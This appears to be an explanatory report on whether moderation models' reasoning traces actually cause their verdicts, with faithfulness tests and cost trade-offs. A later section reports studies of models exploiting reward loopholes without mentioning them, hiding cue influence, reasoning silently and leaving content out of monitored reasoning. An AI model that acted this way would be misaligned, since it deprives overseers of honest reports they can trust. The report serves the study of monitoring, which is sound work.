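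In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced ConsisGuard's alignment stage with DPO, the preference training that *GuardReasoner* adapted. For prompts, DPO scored higher on judged consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58), and responses showed the same pattern. They think preference training improves surface consistency but does less for the internal link between trace and verdict. However, they measure that link with activations much like the ones ConsisGuard's training directly adjusts, so the comparison favours their method.

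The difference in consistency between DPO and ConsisGuard may also be too small to mean much. It is smaller than the difference between the paper's two scores for the same base model, which has identical F1 in two tables but consistency of 8.02 in one and 8.39 in the other.

The judge's instructions cause further problems. They tell the judge to mark a contradiction if the trace detects high-risk words and the verdict is "unharmful". The judge would therefore mark a contradiction in a sound trace for the rent post, which mentions the arson threat before applying the exemption for exaggeration. The instructions also require a trace to rule out every possible harm before a harmless verdict, which favours long traces. Finally, they tell the judge to deduct points for missing a type of harm, which is a grounding error, so the entailment score partly repeats the grounding check.

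Wang and colleagues also use the same scores to select the training traces and grade the finished model. They acknowledge that their evaluator may be biased and call for wider human validation.

### Hallucinated reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI, by contrast, put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard. It believes that seeing how the models reason about a policy is critical to using them well. It had earlier joined other laboratories in asking developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning.

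OpenAI warns that the traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. Its report gives hallucination rates for SimpleQA and PersonQA, two tests of factual recall, but not for moderation traces.

An operator should check a trace that wasn't rewarded in training against the policy before copying it into a notice to a user. But the lack of reward helps the checker, because the model wasn't directly trained to write traces that a judge would approve.

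### Choosing the traces to check

A purely random sample contains too few violations. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, 200 random posts will include about two violations. A team could instead draw 200 posts at random from those the model flagged and 200 from those it passed, then weight each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic.

A third group of traces could come from cases where errors are more likely, such as those involving rules with exceptions, recently edited rules, or posts whose verdict changes between rollouts. The results for this group should stay separate because they don't represent normal traffic. All three groups should include correct verdicts, since a trace can cite an invented rule and still reach the right label.

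If 20 of 200 traces fail, the true failure rate is probably between 6% and 15%. Distinguishing a model that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 8% takes about 3,200 traces from each, or fewer if both models classify the same posts.

### Questions for the judge

A single score from 1 to 10 makes it hard to see what went wrong. Narrow questions work better for finding specific errors, and answering each one requires only part of the material.

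| Question | What the judge sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which verdict do these reasons support? | The trace, without its conclusion or the verdict | Safe, unsafe or unclear |
| Is each rule that the trace cites in the policy? | The policy and the trace | Yes or no, with a quotation |
| Does the post support each statement about it? | The post and the trace | Yes or no, with a quotation |
| Does the trace leave out a rule or exception that matters? | The policy, the post and the trace | A list of omissions |

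A program can compare the first answer with the model's verdict. Hiding the verdict stops the judge from reading support for it into a vague trace. *OS-Oracle* uses a similar comparison in its consistency reward. "Unclear" should be a separate result, because a trace that reaches no conclusion needs a different fix from one that contradicts its label.

The program can also check that each quotation appears in the policy or the post. The judge should answer all of these questions without seeing the correct label, because the label could bias its answers.

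### Testing the judge against people

Judge models can be very bad at this task. In work on reward models, Wang and colleagues asked three models whether critiques were sound and compared their answers with human annotations on 49 examples. They then had the models compare the main points of each critique with those of a human-written critique.

| Judge | Asked directly | Comparing main points with a human critique |
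|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small and the task isn't moderation, but the improvement is large for all three judges. A moderation team could have its policy staff write one or two sentences on the deciding reason for each test post, then give those notes to the judge. The judge should also accept other valid reasons, since a post can break more than one rule.

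To test the judge, two people should read the same traces independently, without seeing its answers. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If 15% of traces are flawed, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reader 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two readers who each approved 85% of traces at random would agree on 74.5% of them. The ARBITER readers agreed on 97.5%, so their kappa was:

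(0.975 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.90

Some other measures of agreement are much less demanding. Kmainasi and colleagues had two judge models rate training traces for memes from 1 to 5, and had three people rate each trace in samples of 200 from two datasets. They report agreement above 0.93 between the judges on an index equal to 1 minus the observed variance divided by the largest possible variance. The largest possible variance on this scale is 4, and two ratings one point apart have a variance of 0.25, so judges who differed by one point on every trace would still score 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94. Average ratings were also above 4, so the agreement figure doesn't show that the judges could recognise a bad trace.

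It is more useful to know what share of flawed traces the judge catches and what share of sound ones it wrongly flags. The team can use both to correct the judge's overall count:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of traces, catches half of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. The estimated failure rate is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.50 − 0.04), or about 17%. If the sample has too few flawed traces to measure the catch rate, the team can create some by taking a sound trace and deleting an exception or reversing the trace's label. These artificial errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so the team should keep the results on them separate.

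### Correcting for length

Meta's experience shows why errors per trace is a poor measure of progress. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, traces average 250 words and ten claims, two of them unsupported, and that after training they average 40 words and two claims, with one unsupported claim for every two traces. Errors per trace would fall from 2 to 0.5, but the share of claims that are unsupported would rise from 20% to 25%.

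A team should therefore report both the share of claims that are unsupported and the number of unsupported claims per trace. It should count a trace with no claims as a separate kind of failure, because its error rate is undefined.

Short traces can also mislead by omission. The trace "The post is a threat" contains no false statement about the rent post, but it leaves out the exemption. Before seeing any model's output, policy staff can list the points that a sound trace must cover for each test post. They can then score every trace for that post, long or short, by the share of those points it covers. Comparing traces of similar length from before and after training also helps, unless nearly all the traces from after training are short.

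### Agreement without influence

Failing the consistency check is evidence about what caused the verdict. If a trace clearly supports "unsafe" and the model answers "safe", that reasoning didn't determine the label. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the trace and the verdict can agree without one causing the other.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a model that learns from ARBITER but gives its verdict without writing a trace. It can write a trace afterwards on request, but this never affects the verdict. One annotator read 100 of these traces and found that the deliberation agreed with the label in 85% of them. ARBITER's deliberations, which come before its verdicts, agreed about as often, although the two studies used different test sets.

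LR-GUARD's text and verdict probably agree because both draw on the same internal processing. The same could happen in a model that writes its trace first. It might recognise a private address in the landlord post, and this could separately produce an accurate trace and the verdict "unsafe". Na found that sampling new traces changed only 2.5% of one reasoning model's verdicts on text. This could be either because the verdicts were fixed before the model wrote the traces, or because every new trace contained the same sound argument and the verdict followed from it.

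## Testing whether the verdict depends on the trace

Tests that change the trace or the input suggest that many verdicts from moderation models trained by imitation don't depend much on the trace's wording, but they don't show that the models reach their verdicts before writing the trace. Nobody appears to have published a test that cuts, edits or replaces the traces of a moderation model trained with reinforcement learning. On other tasks, rewarding correct answers has not reliably made the answers depend more on the traces.

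### Sampling new traces

The simplest test is to have the model judge the same post many times, writing a new trace each time. For the post in which a tenant joked about burning the building down, a tester might collect 16 traces and count how many end in "safe".

If the verdict changes between runs on the same post and policy, that is strong evidence that it depends on the trace. The model's internal state before the first word is the same in every run, so the runs differ only in the words the model samples. If the tester always takes the more probable label and some runs end in "safe" and others in "unsafe", the words in the trace must have caused the difference.

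An unchanged verdict shows much less, because a model that reasons well about easy posts would also give stable verdicts.

Resampling can miss the trace's effect even when the trace reverses the verdict. Suppose the model would label the rent post "unsafe" without a trace, but every trace it writes reaches the exemption and ends in "safe". All 16 verdicts would then agree, although the trace changed each one.

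Na ran this test on a GuardReasoner-style model while developing LeanGuard. Taking a majority vote over several new traces (the paper doesn't give the number) changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na takes the low figure as a sign that the model decides before it reasons, but it is safer to treat it as a rough minimum for how often the verdict depends on the trace. The wording of the trace seems to have decided the verdict on about one input in twenty, and the test doesn't show whether it did on the rest.

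### Reading the verdict from early activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, in this case the final verdict. If it can predict the verdict from activations at the start of the trace, the verdict may already be fixed by then.

Na trained a probe on activations from the point where the model gives its verdict, then applied it to an early and a middle token of the trace. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early token and the end. Na concludes that the verdict was fixed before the model wrote the trace.

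A flat line at 0.67 isn't enough to support that conclusion. Reasoning models' label probabilities usually end up near 0 or 1, so the output of a probe that tracked the decision should probably also move toward 0 or 1 by the end. This probe may instead be measuring how harmful the topic sounds. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, it could also hide large changes. One post's score could rise from 0.40 to 0.90 while another's fell from 0.94 to 0.44, and the average would stay at 0.67.

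*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* used probes more thoroughly, but it studied how four reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request. The findings may not carry over to content moderation, because developers train refusal behaviour into the model, while a moderation model has to apply the rules in its prompt.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. Across the four models, the probes predicted the final decision with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, and their accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the text of that first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before the models generated any reasoning.

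A probe could accurately predict a reasoning model's verdicts by detecting features of the post rather than a decision the model has made. LeanGuard never sees the reasoning model's traces, yet it could predict most of that model's verdicts from the posts alone, because both models are usually right.

A moderation team can check for this by testing whether the probe also predicts the model's mistakes and by comparing the probe with a separate classifier that reads only the post. A better test is to alter the early activations and see whether the verdict changes. ConsisGuard uses causal tracing in this way to find influential components.

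### Does LeanGuard's argument hold?

Na also gives a theoretical reason to doubt the trace. The model writes the trace from the input, so the trace can't add information about the correct label that the input lacks. In symbols:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

Here X is the input, R is the trace and Y is the correct label. This is true, but as Na concedes, it concerns information, not computation. The numbers 4,817 and 3,906 determine their product, but most people need paper to work it out. In the same way, a trace could help a model check a policy with several exceptions.

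The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the final verdict nearly always matches the one the model would have given directly, without a trace. Na calls the largest allowed chance of a mismatch ε and infers that if some share of the direct verdicts is wrong, at least (1 − ε) times that share will still be wrong after the trace.

This doesn't follow, because the mismatches may fall mostly on the mistakes. Suppose 15% of direct verdicts are wrong and ε is 5.08%. Na's formula gives an error rate of at least 14.2% after the trace. But if every changed verdict were a correction, the trace would remove a third of the errors and lower the rate to 9.9%.

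Na also didn't measure ε directly. Resampling compares verdicts that follow different traces, while ε compares a verdict given after a trace with one given without a trace.

The Apple study allows a rough version of the missing comparison. On the OpenAI Moderation set, its model, fine-tuned on the same corpus, was 14.8 percentage points more accurate with a trace than without one, so the trace must have changed at least 14.8% of the verdicts. The figure is probably inflated because the model had not been trained to give verdicts without a trace. Apple's team also found that label probabilities changed sharply during the trace in other models. Both results suggest that the verdict is not always fixed at the start.

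Na has better evidence in the matched pair of Llama models, where the model trained on labels alone was as accurate as the one trained on traces. Yu and colleagues similarly trained one model to reason through their puzzle tasks and another to answer directly. On tasks where the trace had little effect on the answer and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, the reasoning model finished about 5 points less accurate on average. Where the trace had more effect on the answer, made the answer easier to recover, or both, the reasoning model finished 18 points more accurate.

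Equal accuracy is therefore roughly what one would expect if the traces in Na's reasoning model had little effect on its verdicts. It doesn't prove this, because a model can rely on its traces even if a differently trained model can reach the same accuracy without them.

### Cutting the trace short

A tester can also stop the trace partway, make the model give its label, and compare that label with the one it gives after the full trace. If the label stays the same no matter how early the tester stops the trace, the later text probably had no effect on it.

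Yu and colleagues turned this into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning:

score = average of D(p at the cut, p after the full trace), over every possible cut

In the formula, p is the probability of the model's final answer, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If "safe" has a probability of 96% at every cut in the rent post's trace, the score is zero. If it starts at 30% and reaches 96% only when the trace reaches the exemption, the score is well above zero. After reinforcement learning, 18 of the 40 puzzle tasks had scores below 0.1.

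A low score doesn't always mean that the trace was useless. On an easy post, the first sentence may identify the violation and the rest may only elaborate. The test then correctly shows that the later sentences had no effect, but the first may still have affected the verdict.

High scores can also mislead, since a model trained always to write a full trace may give a poor label when interrupted simply because the situation is unfamiliar. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models to decide whether to intervene, adds a useful control by comparing the complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler. If filler works as well as the real trace, the verdict depends on having text in that position rather than on the argument.

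Another problem is that many traces state the verdict just before the label. If a trace ends "so the exemption applies and the post is safe", the model can copy the last word. The label then depends on the trace, but perhaps not on the reasons in it.

ARBITER, which argues both sides before choosing, names a winning side after its deliberation and then gives its label. The label matched the named winner on 99.5% of 200 prompts, but human readers found that it matched the deliberation on only about 85%. The named winner doesn't always follow from the argument, so a tester should remove any stated conclusion before reading the label.

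*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* studied refusals by cutting traces short. For each request, the researchers sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight responses from each cut point. They measured disagreement among the eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This score ranges from 0 when the responses are unanimous to 1 when they are evenly split.

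Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. For comparison, if half of the groups split seven to one and the rest were unanimous, the average would be 0.22. The paper concludes that later thinking mostly follows a direction set early in the trace.

The opening of the trace could still matter. If one opening always led to a refusal and another always led to an answer, there would be no disagreement within each group, even though the opening had decided every verdict. The first-token probes make this less likely, but they were wrong often enough that the first fifth of the trace could have decided the verdict in a fair number of cases.

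The same study found that only 15–34% of traces changed sides, for example by arguing for refusal and then for answering. The researchers cut off each of these traces before and after the change and sampled 100 responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the decision. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the decision toward the side the trace had switched to.

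This method would suit moderation well. In the rent post's trace, for example, a tester could measure the label's probability just before and after the sentence that introduces the exemption.

### Replacing the argument

A stronger test is to give the model an argument for the opposite verdict. For the rent post, the tester replaces the original trace with an argument that the exemption does not apply because the post mentions a real building and a reason for burning it. The tester leaves out the conclusion and checks which label the model produces.

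If the label changes to "unsafe", an argument in the trace can change the model's verdict. This doesn't prove that the model's own reasoning usually affects the verdict, because someone else wrote the new argument and the model may follow any text that appears in the space for its reasoning. As a control, the tester can insert a reworded version of the original argument, which should not change the label.

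If the label stays the same, the model may have ignored the argument, or it may have recognized that the argument was wrong. Suppose the tester inserts the false claim that the policy exempts landlords from a ban on publishing home addresses. A good model should still flag a landlord's address. But if it flags the address without correcting the claim, anyone who reads the trace will find a reason for "safe" followed by the verdict "unsafe".

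*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning, its answer or both change. It finds that most failures come from a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, rather than from reasoning that has no influence. It also describes "silent corrections", where a model abandons the altered reasoning without saying so. These are more likely on tasks where any mistake must be fixed before the reasoning can reach its conclusion.

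Moderation testers need to count silent corrections separately because they protect the label but make the trace a poor record of how the model reached it. The test works best on posts where both arguments are reasonable under the policy, since a model that keeps its label on those posts can't simply be rejecting a bad argument.

### Deleting phrases from the post

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* includes one of the few faithfulness tests on a moderation model. When ARBITER labels a prompt "unsafe", it also lists the words or phrases that make the prompt unsafe. The researchers deleted those phrases from the prompt, ran the whole model again and measured the probability of "unsafe". The table gives the average for each version of ARBITER on its own test set.

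| Training and test data | Original prompt | First phrase deleted | All listed phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The listed phrases clearly matter to the verdict. Deleting all of them lowered the average probability to between 0.19 and 0.56 across all nine combinations of training and test data. The drop was smallest on WildGuardMix, where the average stayed above 0.5, so the model must often have relied on words it didn't list.

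For someone reviewing flagged prompts, this is useful evidence that the highlighted words mark the right part of the text, but it provides little evidence about the reasoning trace. Deleting "burning this building down" from the rent post removes the possible threat, so any competent moderation model would be less likely to flag the post, even one that never reasons. ARBITER also lists the phrases after it gives the label, so writing them can't have influenced the label.

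The researchers didn't run a control that deleted the same number of other words, so some of the drop may come from damaging the prompt. The test also covers only unsafe prompts that ARBITER labelled correctly, so it can't show what causes the model's false positives, which matter most to people whose posts a platform wrongly removes.

### Planting a cue in the input

A tester can also change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, they might attach a note to the rent post saying that a senior moderator has already approved it, or change the author from a private tenant to a police officer. If the verdict changes and the trace doesn't mention the altered detail, the trace has left out a cause of the verdict.

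*The Silent Judge* (2025) used this test on language models that judge the responses of others. It labelled responses as written by a human, a language model or an unknown author, and as new (2025) or old (1950), then swapped the labels. The judges most favoured responses labelled as human, then those labelled as a model's, then those labelled as by an unknown author. They also favoured responses labelled new over those labelled old. The judges did not acknowledge the labels in their written justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise finds that cues about date and education have particularly strong effects and that judges rarely mention them.

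Both papers report a verdict shift rate (the share of verdicts that change when the cues are swapped) and a cue acknowledgment rate (the share of justifications that mention the cue as a reason). A low acknowledgment rate is a problem only where the cue changed the verdict, since a judge that ignores the cue should not give it as a reason. If a note changes 80 verdicts out of 1,000 and four of those 80 traces mention it, the useful figure is the 5% acknowledgment rate among the changed verdicts.

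*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds controls to the design by comparing judgments of the same texts under five conditions: no cue, a true cue, a reversed cue, an irrelevant placebo, and a cue revealed only after the judgment. In a moderation test, the equivalents could be no note, a note giving the correct earlier decision, a note giving the wrong one, a note with only a case number, and a note that arrives after the verdict. The case-number note shows how often any extra text changes the verdict. The late note shows whether the model rewrites its explanation to fit a decision it has just learned.

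Cue tests are especially relevant to models like Meta's, whose prompts can include an account's name, country and follower count. A team can change the country, keep the post the same and look for verdicts that change with no explanation in the trace. An author's identity is relevant under some policies, so the team has to pick cues that the model is supposed to ignore under the team's policy.

A model fails a cue test when the cue affects its verdict but doesn't appear in the trace, which shows that the trace is incomplete. A pass shows only that this cue had no effect or appeared in the trace. The reasons the trace gives could still be irrelevant to the verdict. The pass rate also depends on who decides what counts as a mention, as it did in Young's study of hints.

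### What reinforcement learning does to faithfulness

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a version of the cue test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

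The researchers also found that during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, models mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When the researchers built training tasks with a loophole that earned the reward, models learned to use it almost every time, but in five of six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Outcome rewards can apparently improve faithfulness a little but leave it far from complete.

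Other results are mixed. *RFEval* finds that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful, because the reward depends on the answer even when the trace is incoherent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, even when it isn't designed to. Yu and colleagues found both patterns, depending on the task. If the trace mattered on a task before training, it tended to matter afterwards, though the correlation was only moderate.

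The quality of the reward may matter too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that traces become harder to monitor when the reward doesn't match what the developers want. Wrong labels are a common form of this mismatch in moderation. If content is safe under the correct reading of the policy but is labeled "unsafe", the model is rewarded for a verdict that honest reasoning doesn't support.

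OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (late 2026) suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. It studies how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture increased the ability to reason silently. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model through its reasoning.

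Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

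Most moderation verdicts need far less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a moderation trace is usually a few hundred words at most. A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could probably reach many verdicts without writing out its reasoning, then produce a trace that omits the real reason. The tests measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show whether it would do this. The moderation models described here are also much smaller, and silent reasoning may be harder for them.

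### Training the model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making traces matter more. On eight tasks where traces had almost no effect, reinforcement learning alone left the causal importance score at about 0.05. When they first fine-tuned the model on 64 example traces, the final score was about 0.4. The examples contained the reasoning but not the answers, so the model was learning how to work through the problem. Eight examples helped less, and 512 did about as well as 64.

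The other way is to put the score into the reward. Measuring it at every token would be slow, so Yu and colleagues cut each trace at ten points and added the average score to the usual reward. This raised the score without reducing accuracy.

*Why2Speak* uses a simpler bonus:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Correct is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Dependence is 1 if shortening the trace changes the decision and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct decision that stays the same when the trace is shortened, and 1.3 for a correct decision that changes.

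With only two labels, a model can get the bonus only if its decision after the shortened trace was wrong, because its decision after the full trace must be both correct and different. On an obvious threat, a model that leans towards "safe" at first and then corrects itself gets a higher reward than one that is right from the start. Training could therefore encourage wrong initial decisions, so a moderation team might restrict the bonus to posts that the model gets wrong without a trace.

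Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a separate training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The stage needs no labels or judge model. They report that it made traces more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But a trace that only announced "I will label this unsafe" would also be very informative, so a team using the method for moderation should still test whether the reasons affect the label.

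### A test for a moderation model trained with reinforcement learning

The missing experiment would take few resources. A team could save the model before and after reinforcement learning, give both versions the same posts, and change the text that comes before the label. The posts should be ones where the verdict depends on an exception or a condition. The table shows invented probabilities of "unsafe" for the rent post, first for a model that relies on its trace and then for one whose verdict was already fixed as "safe" before the trace.

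| Text before the label | Relies on the trace | Already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace, without the conclusion | 6% | 4% |
| The same argument, reworded | 7% | 4% |
| No trace | 40% | 5% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 38% | 5% |
| An argument that the exemption doesn't apply | 91% | 7% |

The two models look almost the same when each uses its own trace, but they differ in the bottom three rows. If the figures moved from the middle column towards the right-hand column during training, reinforcement learning would have made the trace less important to the verdict.

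Before the test, the model should also learn to give verdicts without a trace, for example through a short round of training both with and without traces. Otherwise, a strange result with no trace may only reflect an unfamiliar format. Length collapse can also spoil the comparison, because a six-word trace leaves almost nothing to cut or replace. The team should therefore save several versions during training and test those whose traces are still long enough.

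## Choosing what to run and what to keep as a record

Writing a reasoning trace for every post makes moderation slower and more expensive, and cheaper methods now score about as well on standard tests. These methods shorten the trace, write it only on request, replace it with internal computation, or reserve it for difficult posts. The choice of method also changes what an explanation is evidence of. A written explanation can still help a platform fix an unclear rule or answer an appeal, but people tend to trust an answer more when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong.

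### What a trace costs

Na gives a formula for how much more computation a reasoning model needs than LeanGuard, the small label-only encoder:

cost ratio ≥ (T + 1) × (reasoning model's parameters / LeanGuard's parameters)

T is the number of tokens in the trace. For a 100-token trace from the 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratio is 101 × 1.24 / 0.395, or about 317. Na describes the saving as about a hundredfold, which is closer to the number of generation steps alone.

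Both figures probably overestimate the computation, because the formula assumes that the model reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. In practice, language models store intermediate results for text they have already read, so each new token adds only its own computation. If the policy and the post take up 500 tokens, a 100-token trace raises the total from 500 to 600, a factor of 1.2. Multiplying that by the ratio of the model sizes gives an overall ratio of about 4.

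The waiting time grows much more than that, because a model can read its input all at once but has to write a trace one token at a time. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed two eight-billion-parameter models on one GPU. GuardReasoner, which writes a trace, took 4,408 milliseconds per query, about 40 times as long as Llama Guard 3, which doesn't write one and took 111.

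Processing many posts together reduces the average time per post. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA did this on eight GPUs and found that full reasoning traces increased that time by 171%. At those speeds, a million posts would take about 5 hours without traces and 14 hours with them.

But batching doesn't shorten the wait for any one post. ARBITER, the model that generates arguments for both sides before choosing, took 9.8 seconds for a single prompt and 0.66 seconds per prompt in batches of 50, so each batch took about 33 seconds. That may be fine for a backlog of posts, but not for a chatbot whose user is waiting for a reply.

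### Four cheaper arrangements

Sai and colleagues' own model, CoLaGuard, replaces the written trace with internal computation. LR-Guard, from Islam and colleagues, does the same but can also produce a trace afterwards. The table compares versions that always write a full trace with these two models, NVIDIA's one-sentence traces, and AdaGuard's adaptive mode. The NVIDIA times are calculated from the percentages it reported.

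| Cheaper arrangement | Time per item, full trace | Time per item, cheaper | F1, full trace | F1, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence traces (NVIDIA) | 0.051 s | 0.026 s | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 4.41 s | 0.34 s | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| LR-Guard, one prompt at a time | 9.82 s | 0.51 s | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 11.55 s | 7.45 s | 89.7 | 90.3 |

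The rows aren't comparable with each other because the hardware, batch sizes and test sets differ. Within each row, the arrangement that uses less compute loses little or no accuracy.

### Training a model to be brief

The reasoning traces in NVIDIA's training data averaged 15 sentences. Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them to fit limits of one to ten sentences, then fine-tuned a separate model on each version. The models therefore learned to write short arguments, which is safer than cutting off a long one before it reaches a conclusion.

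Writing a one-sentence trace before the verdict took only 35% longer than giving the verdict directly. The main drawback, described earlier, is lower accuracy on unfamiliar policies, so short traces suit policies that resemble the training data.

The sentence comes before the label, so it can affect the verdict, but only a test like those in the previous section can show whether it does. At about 15 tokens, it is also a limited record. The model can write that the rent post threatens arson, but it has little room to explain why the exemption for exaggeration does or doesn't apply. If the sentence doesn't mention the exemption, a reader can't tell whether the model considered it.

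### Reasoning without words

Sai and colleagues built CoLaGuard in stages. They began with a model fine-tuned to write the *GuardReasoner* traces. They then removed the first step of each trace and had the model take its latest internal state as its next input, instead of a word. Later stages replaced more of the trace, until six internal steps had replaced all of it. The finished model runs these six steps and then writes only its labels, which cuts its average output from 289 tokens to 13.

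The internal steps seem to improve this model's performance. Its F1 rose from 80.9 with none of them to 83.8 with all six. But Sai and colleagues had trained it to use six, so some of the drop without them may come from an unfamiliar format.

It is less clear that a moderation model needs such steps. Sai and colleagues point to CoLaGuard's 8.2-point lead over Llama Guard 3, but the two models learned from different data, and Llama Guard 3 is about three times as fast. Their main comparisons don't include a model trained on the same examples as CoLaGuard with labels alone. Na's label-only models did about as well as reasoning models on that corpus, so such a model might match CoLaGuard and cost less to run.

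CoLaGuard does not write out its reasoning, so an operator has none to review. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inherited biases from its training traces, and that these may be harder to detect than in a model with written reasoning. An operator who chooses CoLaGuard should plan to find errors by testing its labels, for example with the cue tests described earlier.

### Reconstructing a trace on request

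LR-Guard, released in October 2026, learned from ARBITER. Islam and colleagues add 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the argument that the prompt is safe, eight for the argument that it is unsafe, and 16 for weighing the two. The model processes all of them in a single pass, without generating text. Training pushes LR-Guard's internal states at these positions to resemble the states ARBITER has while writing the matching passages. If someone asks for an explanation, a second set of trained weights turns LR-Guard's states into text.

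The 19.4-fold speed-up in the paper is partly due to ARBITER being slow, since it writes three passages for every prompt. The speed-up falls to 10.9-fold in batches of 50. If LR-Guard reconstructs the trace every time, it is only 3.5 times as fast as ARBITER for single prompts. But most platforms would need this explanation only for the posts they flag. If they flagged 5% of posts, LR-Guard would take about 0.62 seconds per post on average, compared with 0.51 seconds with no explanations and 9.8 seconds for ARBITER.

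To test whether the internal states affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced them with states from another prompt. When the other prompt had the opposite label, the model generally became less confident in the correct answer. This is reasonable evidence that the verdict depends on the states, but it doesn't show that the reconstructed text describes them accurately.

The paper scores LR-Guard's text on how closely it resembles what ARBITER wrote for the same prompt. Average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1, and a human reader found that all three passages kept ARBITER's meaning in 72 of 100 cases. A high score shows that LR-Guard can reproduce ARBITER's argument, but that argument may not be the reason for LR-Guard's verdict, because ARBITER didn't make the decision.

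LR-Guard's verdict and its reconstructed text are most likely to disagree where ARBITER was wrong. In those cases, Islam and colleagues leave out the parts of training that would copy ARBITER's conclusion into the verdict, but they describe no such exception for the reconstructed text. LR-Guard may therefore learn to give the correct label and then reconstruct an argument for the incorrect one. Swapping the internal states, as in the test above, would help check whether the text and the verdict change together.

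### Giving the verdict first

*YuFeng-XGuard* outputs its label first and explains it only on request, so it needs no special internal steps. An operator can act on the label immediately and set a different cut-off for each category of harm.

Alibaba argues that learning to write explanations makes the model's labels more coherent in general. That may be true, but the model writes its explanation of a particular post after giving the verdict, so the explanation can't affect that verdict.

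In one example in *YuFeng-XGuard*, an online shop bans several kinds of goods, including wildlife and hunting tools. A user asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, stressing that it can also catch weasels. The model labels the request a violation with 67% confidence, which is a defensible reading of the rule. But its explanation relies on considerations that aren't in the shop's rule: wildlife protection laws in "many jurisdictions", possible licensing requirements, and the lack of any mention of legal or ecological safeguards.

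A seller who received that explanation might add a line about local wildlife law, resubmit the listing, and have it blocked again. A better explanation would have quoted the words "hunting tools" so the seller could argue that a mousetrap isn't a hunting tool.

Na similarly suggests attaching an explanation to LeanGuard's verdicts only when an audit requires one. LeanGuard can't write text, so a second model would have to write the explanation, which would be evidence only that the verdict can be defended. That can still be useful, as long as nobody presents it as an account of how LeanGuard produced the verdict.

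### Reasoning only about some posts

In a cascade, a cheap classifier handles most posts and passes the rest to a slower model. The average time is:

average time = cheap model's time + share passed on × slower model's time

A cascade that runs Llama Guard 3 on every post and passes 10% of them on to GuardReasoner would take about 0.55 seconds per post on average, at the speeds Sai and colleagues measured. It would be faster than CoLaGuard only if it passed on less than about 5%. But unlike CoLaGuard, it would leave a readable trace, written before the verdict, for each post it passed on.

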